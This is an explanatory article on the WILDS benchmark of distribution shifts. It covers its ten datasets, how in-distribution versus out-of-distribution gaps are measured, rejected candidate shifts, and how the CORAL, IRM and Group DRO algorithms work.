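# Results from the WILDS benchmark of real-world distribution shifts

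## What WILDS is and what it was built to test

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets for testing machine-learning models on data that differ from their training data in ways that occur in practice. For example, a model trained to find tumours on slides from three hospitals has to find them on slides from another, and a model trained to recognise animals in photos from some cameras has to recognise them in photos from new ones. A Stanford-led team that included researchers at Berkeley, Cornell, Caltech, Microsoft Research and elsewhere released WILDS in December 2020 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2021. The team also published a public leaderboard and a software package that downloads the data and computes the scores.

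Koh, Sagawa and colleagues found in *WILDS* (2020) that, on all ten datasets, models trained the standard way scored much lower on shifted test data than on data without the shift. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, three existing algorithms meant to prevent such losses, clearly beat standard training on only one dataset, and even there a large gap remained.

### Distribution shifts and domains

Machine-learning practitioners usually assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. The Stanford AI Lab's 2021 introduction to the benchmark describes the usual procedure as collecting data, splitting it at random, training on one part and testing on the other. A random split makes the two parts similar, but the data a model is later used on may be different. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested or used on.

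Ecologists, for example, monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, and use a model to sort the photos by species. They typically train the model on photos from existing cameras and then apply it to new ones. But each camera has its own background, angle, light, vegetation and mix of animals. If cows appear mostly in front of one particular fence, a model can lower its training error by using the fence to predict cows, which doesn't help at a camera without the fence. Koh and colleagues suspect that something like this happens in iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset in WILDS. Their standard model scored 47.0 out of 100 on new photos from its training cameras and 31.0 on photos from other cameras.

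Each camera in this example is a *domain*, meaning a labelled source of data. In other datasets the domain is a hospital, a reviewer, or one region in one year. Each data point in WILDS consists of an input $x$ (the photo), the correct answer $y$ (the species) and the domain $d$ (the camera). Algorithms may use $d$ during training. The people who build a dataset decide what counts as a domain, and the label can be coarser than the differences that matter. For one of the satellite datasets, for instance, the exact coordinates of every image are available, but the domain label gives only the year and one of five large regions.

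### Standard training

The technical name for standard training is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. Take $n$ training examples, a model $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $\ell$ that assigns a number to how wrong a prediction is. ERM looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

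The loss for the classification datasets is cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the right answer. For the one dataset where the answer is a continuous number, the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value.

The domain $d_i$ does not appear in the formula. Every example counts equally, so a domain's weight is proportional to its number of examples. In iWildCam, the number of photos per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194, so the busiest camera would have about 44 times the weight of the median one. A model can also reach a low average loss while doing badly on a small domain or relying on clues that work only at particular cameras. None of this matters much if the test data come from the same distribution, because then a low average loss is what the user wants.

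For the ERM results in WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose the training settings and stopping time based on performance on a separate validation set, which for most of the datasets came from domains outside the training set. Even their standard training therefore made slight use of domain information.

### Domain generalization, subpopulation shift and hybrids

WILDS has a common mathematical description for all ten datasets. Each domain $d$ has its own fixed distribution $P_d$ of examples, and the training and test data are mixtures of these distributions with different weights:

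$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

To draw a training photo, one first picks a camera $d$ with probability $q_d^{\text{train}}$, then picks a photo from that camera. Only the probabilities $q_d$ change between training and test. Koh and colleagues exclude from the benchmark problems where the data depend on the model, such as recommendation systems that change their users' behaviour and fraud detectors that fraudsters adapt to.

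In *domain generalization*, no test domain occurs in the training data, so every domain with a positive test weight has a training weight of zero. The aim is usually a low average error on the new domains. In Camelyon17, for example, the model predicts whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. Three Dutch hospitals supply the training slides, a fourth the validation slides and a fifth the test slides. Mathematically, $P_d$ for a new hospital could be anything, so the task is reasonable to attempt only because hospitals are fairly similar. Telling the model which hospital a test patch came from would not help by itself, because the model has not been trained on data from that hospital.

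In *subpopulation shift*, every test domain occurs in the training data, though often rarely, and the aim is a low error on the worst-served domain. The example in WILDS is CivilComments, where the model labels online comments as toxic or not. A majority vote among crowdworkers determined which demographic identities each comment mentions. WILDS uses eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White). Crossing them with the two labels gives 16 groups, and a model's score is its accuracy on the worst group. Comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data. Getting half of them wrong would add less than two percentage points to a model's average error, so ERM does little to prevent it. CivilComments fits the mixture description slightly loosely, because one comment can mention several identities and so belong to several groups.

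Some applications combine the two settings. In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), models sort satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. Both sets cover the same five world regions, with far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Models are scored on accuracy in their worst region, so they have to do well on later years in every region.

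### The ten datasets

The first five datasets in the table are domain generalization problems, CivilComments is the only pure subpopulation shift, and the last four are hybrids.

| Dataset | Input | Prediction | Domain | Number of domains | Labelled examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | camera-trap photo | animal species | camera | 323 | 203,029 | macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | patch of a tissue slide | tumour or not | hospital | 5 | 455,954 | average accuracy |
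| RxRx1 | microscope image of cells | genetic treatment | experimental batch | 51 | 125,510 | average accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | molecule, as a graph | results of 128 lab tests | scaffold (group of similar molecules) | 120,084 | 437,929 | average precision, averaged over tests |
| GlobalWheat | photo of a wheat field | boxes around wheat heads | image-taking session | 47 | 6,515 | accuracy, averaged over sessions |
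| CivilComments | online comment | toxic or not | identity mentioned × label | 16 | 448,000 | worst-group accuracy |
| FMoW | satellite image | building or land use | year × region | 16 × 5 | 141,696 | worst-region accuracy |
| PovertyMap | satellite image | wealth index | country × urban or rural | 23 × 2 | 19,669 | lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Amazon | product review | star rating | reviewer | 3,920 | 539,502 | accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
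| Py150 | Python code | next token | code repository | 8,421 | 150,000 | accuracy on class and method names |

Some published counts for the WILDS datasets disagree. The original paper gives 2,586 reviewers for Amazon, which omits one of the two evaluation sets of 1,334 reviewers. It also gives 523,846 images for FMoW, which is the size of the larger collection the WILDS images come from. For both datasets, the table uses the counts in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021). Both papers give 8,421 repositories for Py150, although the training, validation and test sets add up to 8,209. The extension also added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets but didn't change the labelled data or the metrics, so scores from before and after it are comparable.

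Three of the datasets show how different the domains can be in kind:

- RxRx1 comes from the biotechnology company Recursion, which ran the same experiment 51 times. In each run, technicians treated cells with short RNA molecules that each suppress mainly one gene, and the model has to tell from an image which of 1,139 treatments the cells received. Temperature, humidity and reagent concentration vary a little between runs despite attempts to control them, and this changes how the cells look. Almost every treatment occurs in every run, so the mix of answers barely changes.
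- In OGB-MolPCBA the test molecules differ in structure from the training molecules, as they would in a search for new drugs. The training set holds the 44,930 largest scaffolds, with 7.8 molecules each on average, and each of the 43,793 test scaffolds has a single molecule.
- GlobalWheat has training photos from five European countries and test photos from North America and Australia, where wheat varieties, planting density and camera equipment differ.

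The metrics differ because the developers chose each one to suit its application. About a third of the iWildCam images contain no animal, so a model that always answered "empty" would be right a third of the time, but ecologists care most about rare species. iWildCam therefore uses macro F1, which is calculated for each species from the share of the model's identifications that are right and the share of the species' photos that it finds. These scores are then averaged over species, so an endangered one counts as much as a common one. Similarly, on Py150, an average over all tokens (the units of code that the model predicts) would give a lot of weight to common ones such as punctuation marks, while programmers mainly want help with the names of classes and methods. Nine in ten reviewers get at least the accuracy reported for Amazon, so that score reflects how the model does on the reviewers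 it serves poorly. Because the metrics differ, a ten-point gap on one dataset does not mean the same as a ten-point gap on another.

### What the developers required of a dataset

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field and chose datasets by three criteria. The distribution shift had to cause a real drop in performance, the dataset had to be relevant to real use, and the training data had to contain something an algorithm could learn from to do better.

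The performance drop is the difference between a model's scores with and without the shift. The developers obtained the no-shift score in one of five ways, depending on what data they had. They rejected several candidate datasets because the shift did not cause a large drop. On BDD100K, a set of driving scenes, a model that recognised which kinds of object were present did almost as well when the weather, time of day or location changed. Another rejected dataset covered police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a stopped pedestrian was carrying a weapon. Predictions were much less precise for Black pedestrians than for white ones. But a model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians had a precision of 0.131 for that group, against 0.135 for a model trained on an equal number of stops of all pedestrians. More relevant training data did not help, so the disparity did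 not come from a distribution shift. The developers suspect that the data for Black pedestrians is noisier, possibly because of biased policing. Because they kept only datasets with a large drop, WILDS is not a random sample of real-world shifts, and the large gaps in all ten datasets are not evidence that most shifts in practice cause one.

A dataset's relevance to real use depends on its data, its task and metric, and its split into training and test sets, and it can be realistic in some of these respects but not others. Training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and testing it at night uses real photos but an unrealistic split, because any sensible training set would include photos from both day and night. Ecologists often want to know how many individual animals live in an area, so sorting photos by species is a step removed from their real task, though still useful.

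Earlier tests mostly used shifts that researchers had constructed themselves. Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits, and PACS trains a model on cartoons and other stylised pictures, then tests it on photographs. Such tests isolate a single, well-defined change, which makes for clean experiments, but success on them may not carry over to other shifts. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

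The third criterion, which the developers call potential leverage, exists because no algorithm can prepare a model for an arbitrary change. Each WILDS dataset has training data from several labelled domains, so that an algorithm can in principle identify patterns that hold across domains. The leverage this gives varies widely, since iWildCam has 243 training cameras and Py150 has 5,477 training repositories, but Camelyon17 has only three training hospitals. Earlier work suggests that the Camelyon17 problem is solvable. On a variant of the same slides, methods that vary the stain colours of the training images closed the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals. However, those methods rely on prior knowledge that staining is the main difference between hospitals, which is not built into a general-purpose algorithm.

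## How the gap between familiar and new data is measured

The ID-OOD gap is a model's score without the distribution shift minus its score with the shift. The score with the shift comes from training the model on the official training set and testing it on the official test set. The score without the shift is harder to define, because there are several ways to remove a shift and they can give quite different scores for the same dataset.

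### Why held-out training data can mislead

A common approach is to hold out some data from the training domains and compare the model's score on that data with its score on the new domains. This takes little extra computation because it requires only one model. But the two scores come from different test data, and some data are harder than others for any model. For example, farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and tightly packed wheat heads are harder to tell apart. A model would do worse on photos from those regions even if it had trained on them.

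To put this in symbols, write $S(A \to B)$ for the score of a model that trains on data from $A$ and is then tested on data from $B$. The usual gap is the sum of two parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S(P^{\text{train}} \to P^{\text{train}}) - S(P^{\text{train}} \to P^{\text{test}}) = {} & \underbrace{S(P^{\text{train}} \to P^{\text{train}}) - S(P^{\text{test}} \to P^{\text{test}})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} \\
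& + \underbrace{S(P^{\text{test}} \to P^{\text{test}}) - S(P^{\text{train}} \to P^{\text{test}})}_{\text{loss from the shift}}
\end{aligned}
$$

A more robust training algorithm can recover at most the loss from the shift. The new domains may also be easier than the familiar ones, in which case the usual gap understates the loss from the shift and may hide it altogether.

### The five in-distribution measures

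Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain the ID score. A *test-to-test* comparison trains a second model on data from the test domains and compares it with the standard model on the same test set. Only the training data differ, so the difference in scores is exactly the loss from the shift. For a fair comparison, the second model needs as much training data as the first, but in WILDS the official training set usually holds most of the data. The developers did not use this measure for any of the ten datasets, but they used it on several candidate datasets that they rejected.

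The *mixed-to-test* comparison needs less test data. Researchers move part of the test data into the training set, usually remove an equal number of the original training examples, and test on the rest. The test distribution stays fixed, as before, but the model now has to fit both the old and new domains. It may therefore score lower than a model trained only on the new ones, which may make the gap look too small. The comparison is also a check on the dataset. If no single model can fit both sets of domains, the problem is in the model or its inputs, and a better training algorithm is unlikely to help.

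*Train-to-train* is the common approach described above, which uses held-out data from the training domains. It is reasonable when there are many domains and the developers have assigned them to training and test at random, as they did with the cameras in iWildCam and most of the repositories in Py150. Neither set should then be systematically harder, but random assignment balances difficulty only on average. In iWildCam the standard model's macro F1 was 37.4 on the 32 validation cameras and 31.0 on the 48 test cameras, partly because the two sets contain different species and macro F1 averages over the species present. Camelyon17's main result is also a train-to-train figure, although five hospitals are far too few for differences in difficulty to average out, and the developers picked the test hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive.

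For datasets scored on the group where the model does worst, the *average* measure takes the model's average score as the ID score and that group's score as the OOD score. It needs no extra data or training. But a group can score badly because its examples are hard or its labels are noisy, and the gap then includes that effect.

A *random split* pools the training and test data, shuffles them and divides them again, keeping the training set the same size. The developers used one for OGB-MolPCBA, following earlier work on the same molecules. They could not run a mixed-to-test comparison because each test scaffold has only one molecule, which cannot be divided between training and test. The random split does not hold the test data fixed. Some of the shift also remains, because many molecules in the reshuffled test set still have a scaffold that the training set lacks. Koh and colleagues think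 the measured gap is probably too small for that reason.

### A worked example: wheat heads

The developers ran both a train-to-train and a mixed-to-test comparison on GlobalWheat, where the model draws boxes around wheat heads. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box enough: the area the two share must be at least half of the area they cover together. The accuracy for one photo is

$$\frac{\text{heads found}}{\text{heads found} + \text{heads missed} + \text{false boxes}}$$

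and the final score averages over the photos in each session and then over sessions.

A model trained on European photos scored 77.1 on held-out photos from the same European sessions and 51.2 on photos from North America and Australia, a gap of 25.9 points. For the mixed-to-test comparison, the developers randomly split the photos from each test session in half, put one half into the training set in place of European photos, and tested on the other half. The model trained on this mixed set scored 63.3, and the model trained only on European photos scored 49.6 on the same test photos, a gap of 13.7 points.

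About half of the apparent gap therefore came from the difficulty of the test photos. Using the same half of the test photos throughout, the equation above gives a total gap of 27.5 points, with 13.8 from difficulty and 13.7 from the shift. Difficulty's true share is probably a little lower, because only about a quarter of the mixed training set came from the test sessions, and a model trained on more of those photos might have scored above 63.3.

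Results vary widely between sessions. At Saskatoon in Canada, the European model scored 77.1 and the mixed model 78.3, so the new location hardly mattered. In four sessions from Kansas, the European model scored between 48.7 and 53.2 and the mixed model between 68.3 and 73.6. These photos are not especially hard, and the shift caused almost all of the drop. In one Arizona session, the European model scored 16.0, but the mixed model reached only 34.7. Koh and colleagues attribute this to strong contrast in the photos and wheat heads hidden under leaves. The European model's score there appears to be 61 points below its 77.1 at Saskatoon, and the shift accounts for about 19 of those points.

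The train-to-train comparison can also understate a shift when the held-out training data is harder than the test data. On RxRx1, the train-to-train gap is 6.0 points (35.9 against 29.9), while the mixed-to-test gap is 9.9 (39.8 against 29.9). The train-to-train gap is smaller because the held-out training images include slightly more of a rare cell type on which the models do badly.

### Dividing up a loss without retraining

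A mixed-to-test comparison requires enough labelled test data to train on. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for cases where there are only enough labels to test a model. They train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and treat the inputs that it cannot place with confidence as common to both. By reweighting the data towards these shared inputs, they estimate how the model would do on them under training conditions and under test conditions. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the test distribution, $S$ the distribution of shared inputs, and $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ the model's expected loss on input $x$ under $P$ and $Q$. The increase in loss then has three parts:

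$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = {} & \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the hard but familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{same inputs, different answers}} \\
& + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Cai and colleagues built a test case from census data, in which a model that predicts whether a person has a job was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop in accuracy to the same inputs having different correct answers in the two states, 0.8 to hard but familiar inputs and 1.4 to rare or unseen ones. The model had no information on education, which differed between the two samples. When Cai and colleagues added it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

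They also applied the method to FMoW, using the model's internal features as the inputs. For standard training, changes in the inputs accounted for most of the loss. This share was different for a model trained on the same images with another algorithm, so it depends on the model and does not measure how hard the test data are in themselves. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies the method to a model for tabular data.

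A mixed-to-test comparison can also understate the harm from a shift that changes the answers rather than the inputs. If the same input has different correct answers in the old and new domains, and nothing in the input identifies the domain, a single model cannot be right in both. The mixed model will then score badly too, so the gap will look small even though the shift is causing the errors. This is probably a minor problem for the WILDS photographs. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues examined 7,650 pairs of training and test distributions from three tabular datasets and found that changes in the answers were more common there, whereas in image data changes in the inputs dominate. They attribute this to images usually containing everything needed to label them, while tables often lack relevant variables.

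### The gaps on the ten datasets

The table shows the main results of Koh and colleagues for standard training, grouped by ID measure. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across repeated training runs. Each dataset has its own metric, listed in the earlier table of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | ID measure | Same test data for both scores? | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | mixed-to-test | yes | 39.8 (0.2) | 29.9 (0.4) | 9.9 |
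| GlobalWheat | mixed-to-test | yes | 63.3 (1.7) | 49.6 (1.9) | 13.7 |
| FMoW | mixed-to-test | yes | 48.6 (0.9) | 32.3 (1.3) | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | mixed-to-test | yes | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.15 |
| iWildCam | train-to-train | no | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | train-to-train | no | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) | 22.9 |
| Py150 | train-to-train | no | 75.4 (0.4) | 67.9 (0.1) | 7.5 |
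| CivilComments | average | no | 92.2 (0.1) | 56.0 (3.6) | 36.2 |
| Amazon | average | no | 71.9 (0.1) | 53.8 (0.8) | 18.1 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | random split | no | 34.4 (0.9) | 27.2 (0.3) | 7.2 |

The order of the gaps depends on how they are measured. In the table, GlobalWheat and FMoW have smaller gaps than Camelyon17. With train-to-train comparisons throughout, GlobalWheat (25.9) and FMoW (26.0) would both have larger gaps than Camelyon17, and RxRx1 would drop below Py150.

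CivilComments has the largest gap, but that gap is the difference between accuracy on all comments and accuracy on the worst-scoring of 16 groups, and some of it may arise because that group's comments are harder to judge. For Amazon, the ID and OOD scores come from the same unseen reviewers, and the ID score is the average over them. The gap therefore measures how much the model's accuracy varies among new reviewers and excludes any loss that occurs because they are new. Some of the gap is chance, since with 75 reviews each, reviewers' scores would differ somewhat even if the model were equally good for all of them.

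Most of the gaps are many times larger than the spread between runs. Camelyon17 has the widest spread among the datasets scored in percentages, but its results average ten seeds, so the mean OOD score is uncertain by only about 2 points. For PovertyMap, the developers trained one model on each of five different divisions of the countries, so the spread of 0.06 mostly reflects that some countries are harder to predict than others.

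### Choosing a model with OOD validation data

Every score in the table also depends on how the developers chose the model. They picked the training settings (such as the learning rate) and the stopping time that scored best on a validation set. For most datasets this is an OOD validation set, with its own cameras, hospital or countries. The main exception is CivilComments, where the validation comments come from the same distribution as the rest and the developers chose the model by its worst-group accuracy.

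An OOD validation set resembles the situation the model will face, but it uses up labelled domains that could have gone into training. Camelyon17 could have had four training hospitals instead of three. To check how much the choice mattered, the developers selected standard models on ID validation data instead, for the six datasets where they could. OOD scores did not change on Amazon, Py150 and PovertyMap (53.8, 67.9 and 0.46). They fell slightly on the other three, from 31.0 to 29.8 on iWildCam and from 32.8 to 31.9 on FMoW. The largest drop was 4.5 points on Camelyon17, which is still less than that dataset's spread across seeds.

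Selecting models on out-of-distribution data also slightly lowers their in-distribution scores, since the developers did not tune them for familiar data. Koh and colleagues therefore consider the gaps in the table slight underestimates.

Other researchers select models on ID validation data instead. In DomainBed, an earlier collection of domain generalization tests, this gave better OOD results than validation on an unfamiliar domain. Koh and colleagues suggest that this may be because DomainBed has fewer domains, which differ more from one another, such as cartoons and photographs. A model that does well on cartoons may not be the best one for photographs. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), which compares nine methods for models that combine several kinds of input, follows DomainBed and selects only on validation data from the training domains, so a method's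 score there is not directly comparable with its score on WILDS.

### The shifts that did little harm

As noted earlier, the ten datasets cannot show how often real shifts do damage, but the candidates that the developers turned down give some idea. Koh and colleagues published results for nine shifts in five collections of data:

| Data and task | Change from training to test | ID measure | ID score against OOD score |
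|---|---|---|---|
| New York police stops: does the person have a weapon? | all pedestrians → Black pedestrians | test-to-test | precision 0.131 against 0.135 |
| New York police stops | all boroughs → the Bronx | test-to-test | precision 0.074 against 0.075 |
| Driving scenes: which kinds of object are present? | day and night → no daytime images | train-to-train | 87.1 against 89.7 |
| Driving scenes | New York → California | train-to-train | 87.9 against 86.9 |
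| Amazon reviews: star rating | up to 2013 → 2014–2018 | test-to-test | at most 1.1 points lower in any year |
| Amazon reviews | four product categories → other categories | test-to-test | clothing 83.0 against 75.2, pet supplies 78.8 against 76.8, mostly smaller drops elsewhere |
| Yelp reviews: star rating | up to 2013 → 2014–2019 | test-to-test | at most 3.1 points lower in any year |
| Yelp reviews | known reviewers → new reviewers | train-to-train | 70.9 against 71.5 |
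| DNA: does a given protein bind here? | some cell types → another cell type | test-to-test | 65.4 against 59.6 for one protein, 62.4 against 42.9 for another |

Training the model only on police stops in the Bronx did not make it more precise there, just as training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not help in the case described earlier.

The evidence on driving scenes is weaker, since the developers ran only train-to-train comparisons. The score rose on images without daylight, which could mean that darkness does no harm or that those images are easier to label. The task also matters, since other researchers had found that models did worse at night when outlining objects or drawing boxes around them. The developers suspect that recognising tail lights is enough to tell that a car is present.

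The Amazon categories show why the in-distribution (ID) measure matters. A model trained on books, films, household goods and electronics scored 75.4 on those four categories, and between 69.4 (luxury beauty) and 91.2 (gift cards) on others. Many unfamiliar categories were easier than the familiar ones. After the developers controlled for difficulty, performance dropped clearly on clothing and little or not at all on most categories, although some of the comparison models had fewer training reviews, so their scores may be too low.

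Protein binding was the only candidate with a large loss. Some proteins switch genes on or off by attaching to DNA, and the places where they attach differ between cell types. The model receives the DNA sequence and a measurement of how accessible the DNA is in the given cell type. The developers tested two proteins, MAX and JUND, using each cell type in turn as the test domain. The gap was modest for MAX and large for JUND. For JUND, however, a model trained on several cell types scored only 54.1 on those types, while models trained on a single type averaged 62.4. The model trained on several types could not fit them all, which points to a problem with the model or its inputs.

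The developers also tried testing on liver alone, where the training cells came from laboratory cell lines and the liver cells from a human donor. The train-to-train gap for MAX was 23.3 points (68.3 against 45.0). But a model trained on liver reached only 57.6, so nearly half the gap arose because liver was harder to predict, much as in GlobalWheat. Scores also varied widely between random seeds for some cell types, and the developers left the dataset out of the benchmark.

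Eight of the nine published candidates did not cause a large and consistent drop in performance that the developers could attribute to the shift. These cases can't show how often shifts cause such drops, because the developers presented them as examples and had been looking for harmful shifts. Still, they suggest that many plausible changes of place, time or user lower a standard model's performance by only a few points.

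The later paper *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) supports this. It collects 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from sources such as surveys and medical records, with a looser entry requirement that the gap only be statistically significant. The accuracy gaps range from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a different region, to 34.49, for predicting whether pupils at other schools will answer their next question correctly. The median is 5.12 points, and only four tasks exceed 10. These are train-to-train gaps, so they include differences in difficulty. Across all tasks and models, ID accuracy and the change in the proportion of positive answers together account for 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy.

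## CORAL, IRM and Group DRO against standard training

Koh and colleagues tested whether three existing algorithms, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, do better than ERM on the shifted test data in the WILDS datasets. Unlike ERM, all three use the domain labels during training. CORAL and IRM add a penalty to the training loss that discourages the model from relying on features specific to some domains, while Group DRO changes how much weight each domain gets. All three trained models need only the input $x$ at test time.

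### CORAL: matching the features of different domains

A neural network classifier has two parts. The featurizer turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear classifier turns the features into a prediction. CORAL (short for correlation alignment) works on the features. For each minibatch, the small set of examples used in one training step, it does the following:

1. It computes the features of every example.
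2. For each domain $d$ in the minibatch, it computes the mean of the features, $\mu_d$, and their covariance matrix $C_d$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
3. It compares every pair of domains and adds the differences to the prediction loss.

Without scaling constants, the training loss is

$$\text{average prediction loss} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{d<d'} \Big( \lVert \mu_d - \mu_{d'} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_d - C_{d'} \rVert_F^2 \Big)$$

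where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. For example, if a model has a single feature with mean 2.0 and variance 1.0 at one hospital, and mean 3.0 and variance 1.5 at another, the penalty is $1.0^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$. A featurizer that gave every input the same features would have no penalty at all but would be useless, so the prediction loss has to stay in the formula.

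Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, developed the method for a different problem, where unlabelled data from the test domain is available during training. Their penalty compares only the covariances of the labelled training data and the unlabelled test-domain data. A longer paper, *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), argues that minimizing the classification loss alone would probably overfit the training domain, and that $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy there and alignment with the test domain. In WILDS the algorithm has no data from the test domains, so it aligns the training domains with one another, in the hope that features that look alike at the three training hospitals will also look alike at the test hospital.

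### IRM: one classifier that is best everywhere

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) allow the features to differ between domains, as long as their relation to the right answer stays the same. Their example is a model that learns to tell cows from camels. In photos from one country, 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in photos from another, 90% do. The best classifier based on the background would therefore differ between the countries, but the relation between a cow's shape and the right answer should be the same in both.

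Formally, they look for features $\Phi$ such that a single classifier $w$ on top of them is the best possible classifier in every training domain. Searching for this directly is hard, because each candidate $\Phi$ requires solving a separate optimization problem for each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, is

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{d} \Big( R_d(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R_d(w\cdot\Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

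Here $R_d$ is the average loss in domain $d$, $\Phi$ is now the whole model, and the classifier $w$ is a number fixed at 1.0 that multiplies the model's output. The gradient measures how the loss in a domain would change if the outputs were scaled up or down slightly. If it is zero in every domain, rescaling the outputs would not lower the loss in any of them, and the penalty is zero.

An example from the paper shows why this can work. The task is to predict $Y$ from two inputs. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$:

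$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in the first training domain and 20 in the second. If both domains count equally, the best prediction from $X_2$ alone is $0.968\,X_2$, with a mean squared error of 0.96 in the first domain and 0.98 in the second. Predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ gives much larger errors, 10 and 20. ERM therefore relies heavily on $X_2$, and its predictions can be arbitrarily wrong in a new domain where $X_2$ no longer follows $Y$.

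The best coefficient for $X_2$ is 0.952 in the first domain and 0.976 in the second. At 0.968, the gradient with respect to $w$ is therefore about +0.62 in the first domain and −0.62 in the second. The gradients cancel in ERM's total, but IRM squares each one before adding them, which gives a penalty of $0.78\lambda$. The best coefficient for $X_1$ is exactly 1 in both domains, so IRM adds no penalty for predicting from $X_1$.

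IRM's total loss is $1.94 + 0.78\lambda$ for the model that uses $X_2$ and 30 for the model that uses $X_1$, so the $X_1$ model has the lower loss only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is above about 36. With $\lambda = 1$, IRM would still rely on the misleading clue.

The same example illustrates an objection by Arjovsky and colleagues to methods that match feature distributions, as CORAL does. The variance of $X_1$ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so a matching penalty discourages the model from using the one input that is reliable in both.

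### Group DRO: minimizing the worst group's loss

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In WILDS the groups are the training domains. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that the highest group loss is also the highest loss over all possible mixtures of the groups. Group DRO thus prepares a model for any change in the proportions of the training groups, which is what happens in subpopulation shift. A new hospital is not a mixture of the old ones, so the algorithm offers no such protection in domain generalization.

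Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight $q_g$ and alternate between two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta_q \ell_{g'}}} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla_\theta\, \ell_g$$

The first update raises the weights of groups with a high loss $\ell_g$, and the second is an ordinary training step on the weighted loss. The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change, respectively.

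Suppose there are two hospitals, A and B, each with weight 0.5, and that the model's average loss in a minibatch is 2.0 on A and 0.5 on B. With $\eta_q = 0.01$, one update goes as follows:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Loss | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Multiplier | $e^{0.020} = 1.0202$ | $e^{0.005} = 1.0050$ |
| Product | 0.5101 | 0.5025 |
| New weight (product divided by 1.0126) | 0.504 | 0.496 |

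The training step then minimizes $0.504 \times \ell_A + 0.496 \times \ell_B$. Each update barely changes the weights, but the changes compound. If the losses stayed the same, A's weight would reach 0.82 after 100 updates and 0.99 after 300. Normally, A's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. If A's loss can't fall, perhaps because its labels are noisy, its weight keeps growing until the model trains almost entirely on A and neglects B.

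Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO can greatly improve worst-group accuracy, but only if the model does not fit the training data perfectly. They tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and blond men were rare. When training ran to convergence, both ERM and Group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group. Both models had fitted nearly every training photo, so no group had a high loss to reduce. When training stopped early, ERM scored 25.0% on the worst group and Group DRO scored 88.3%.

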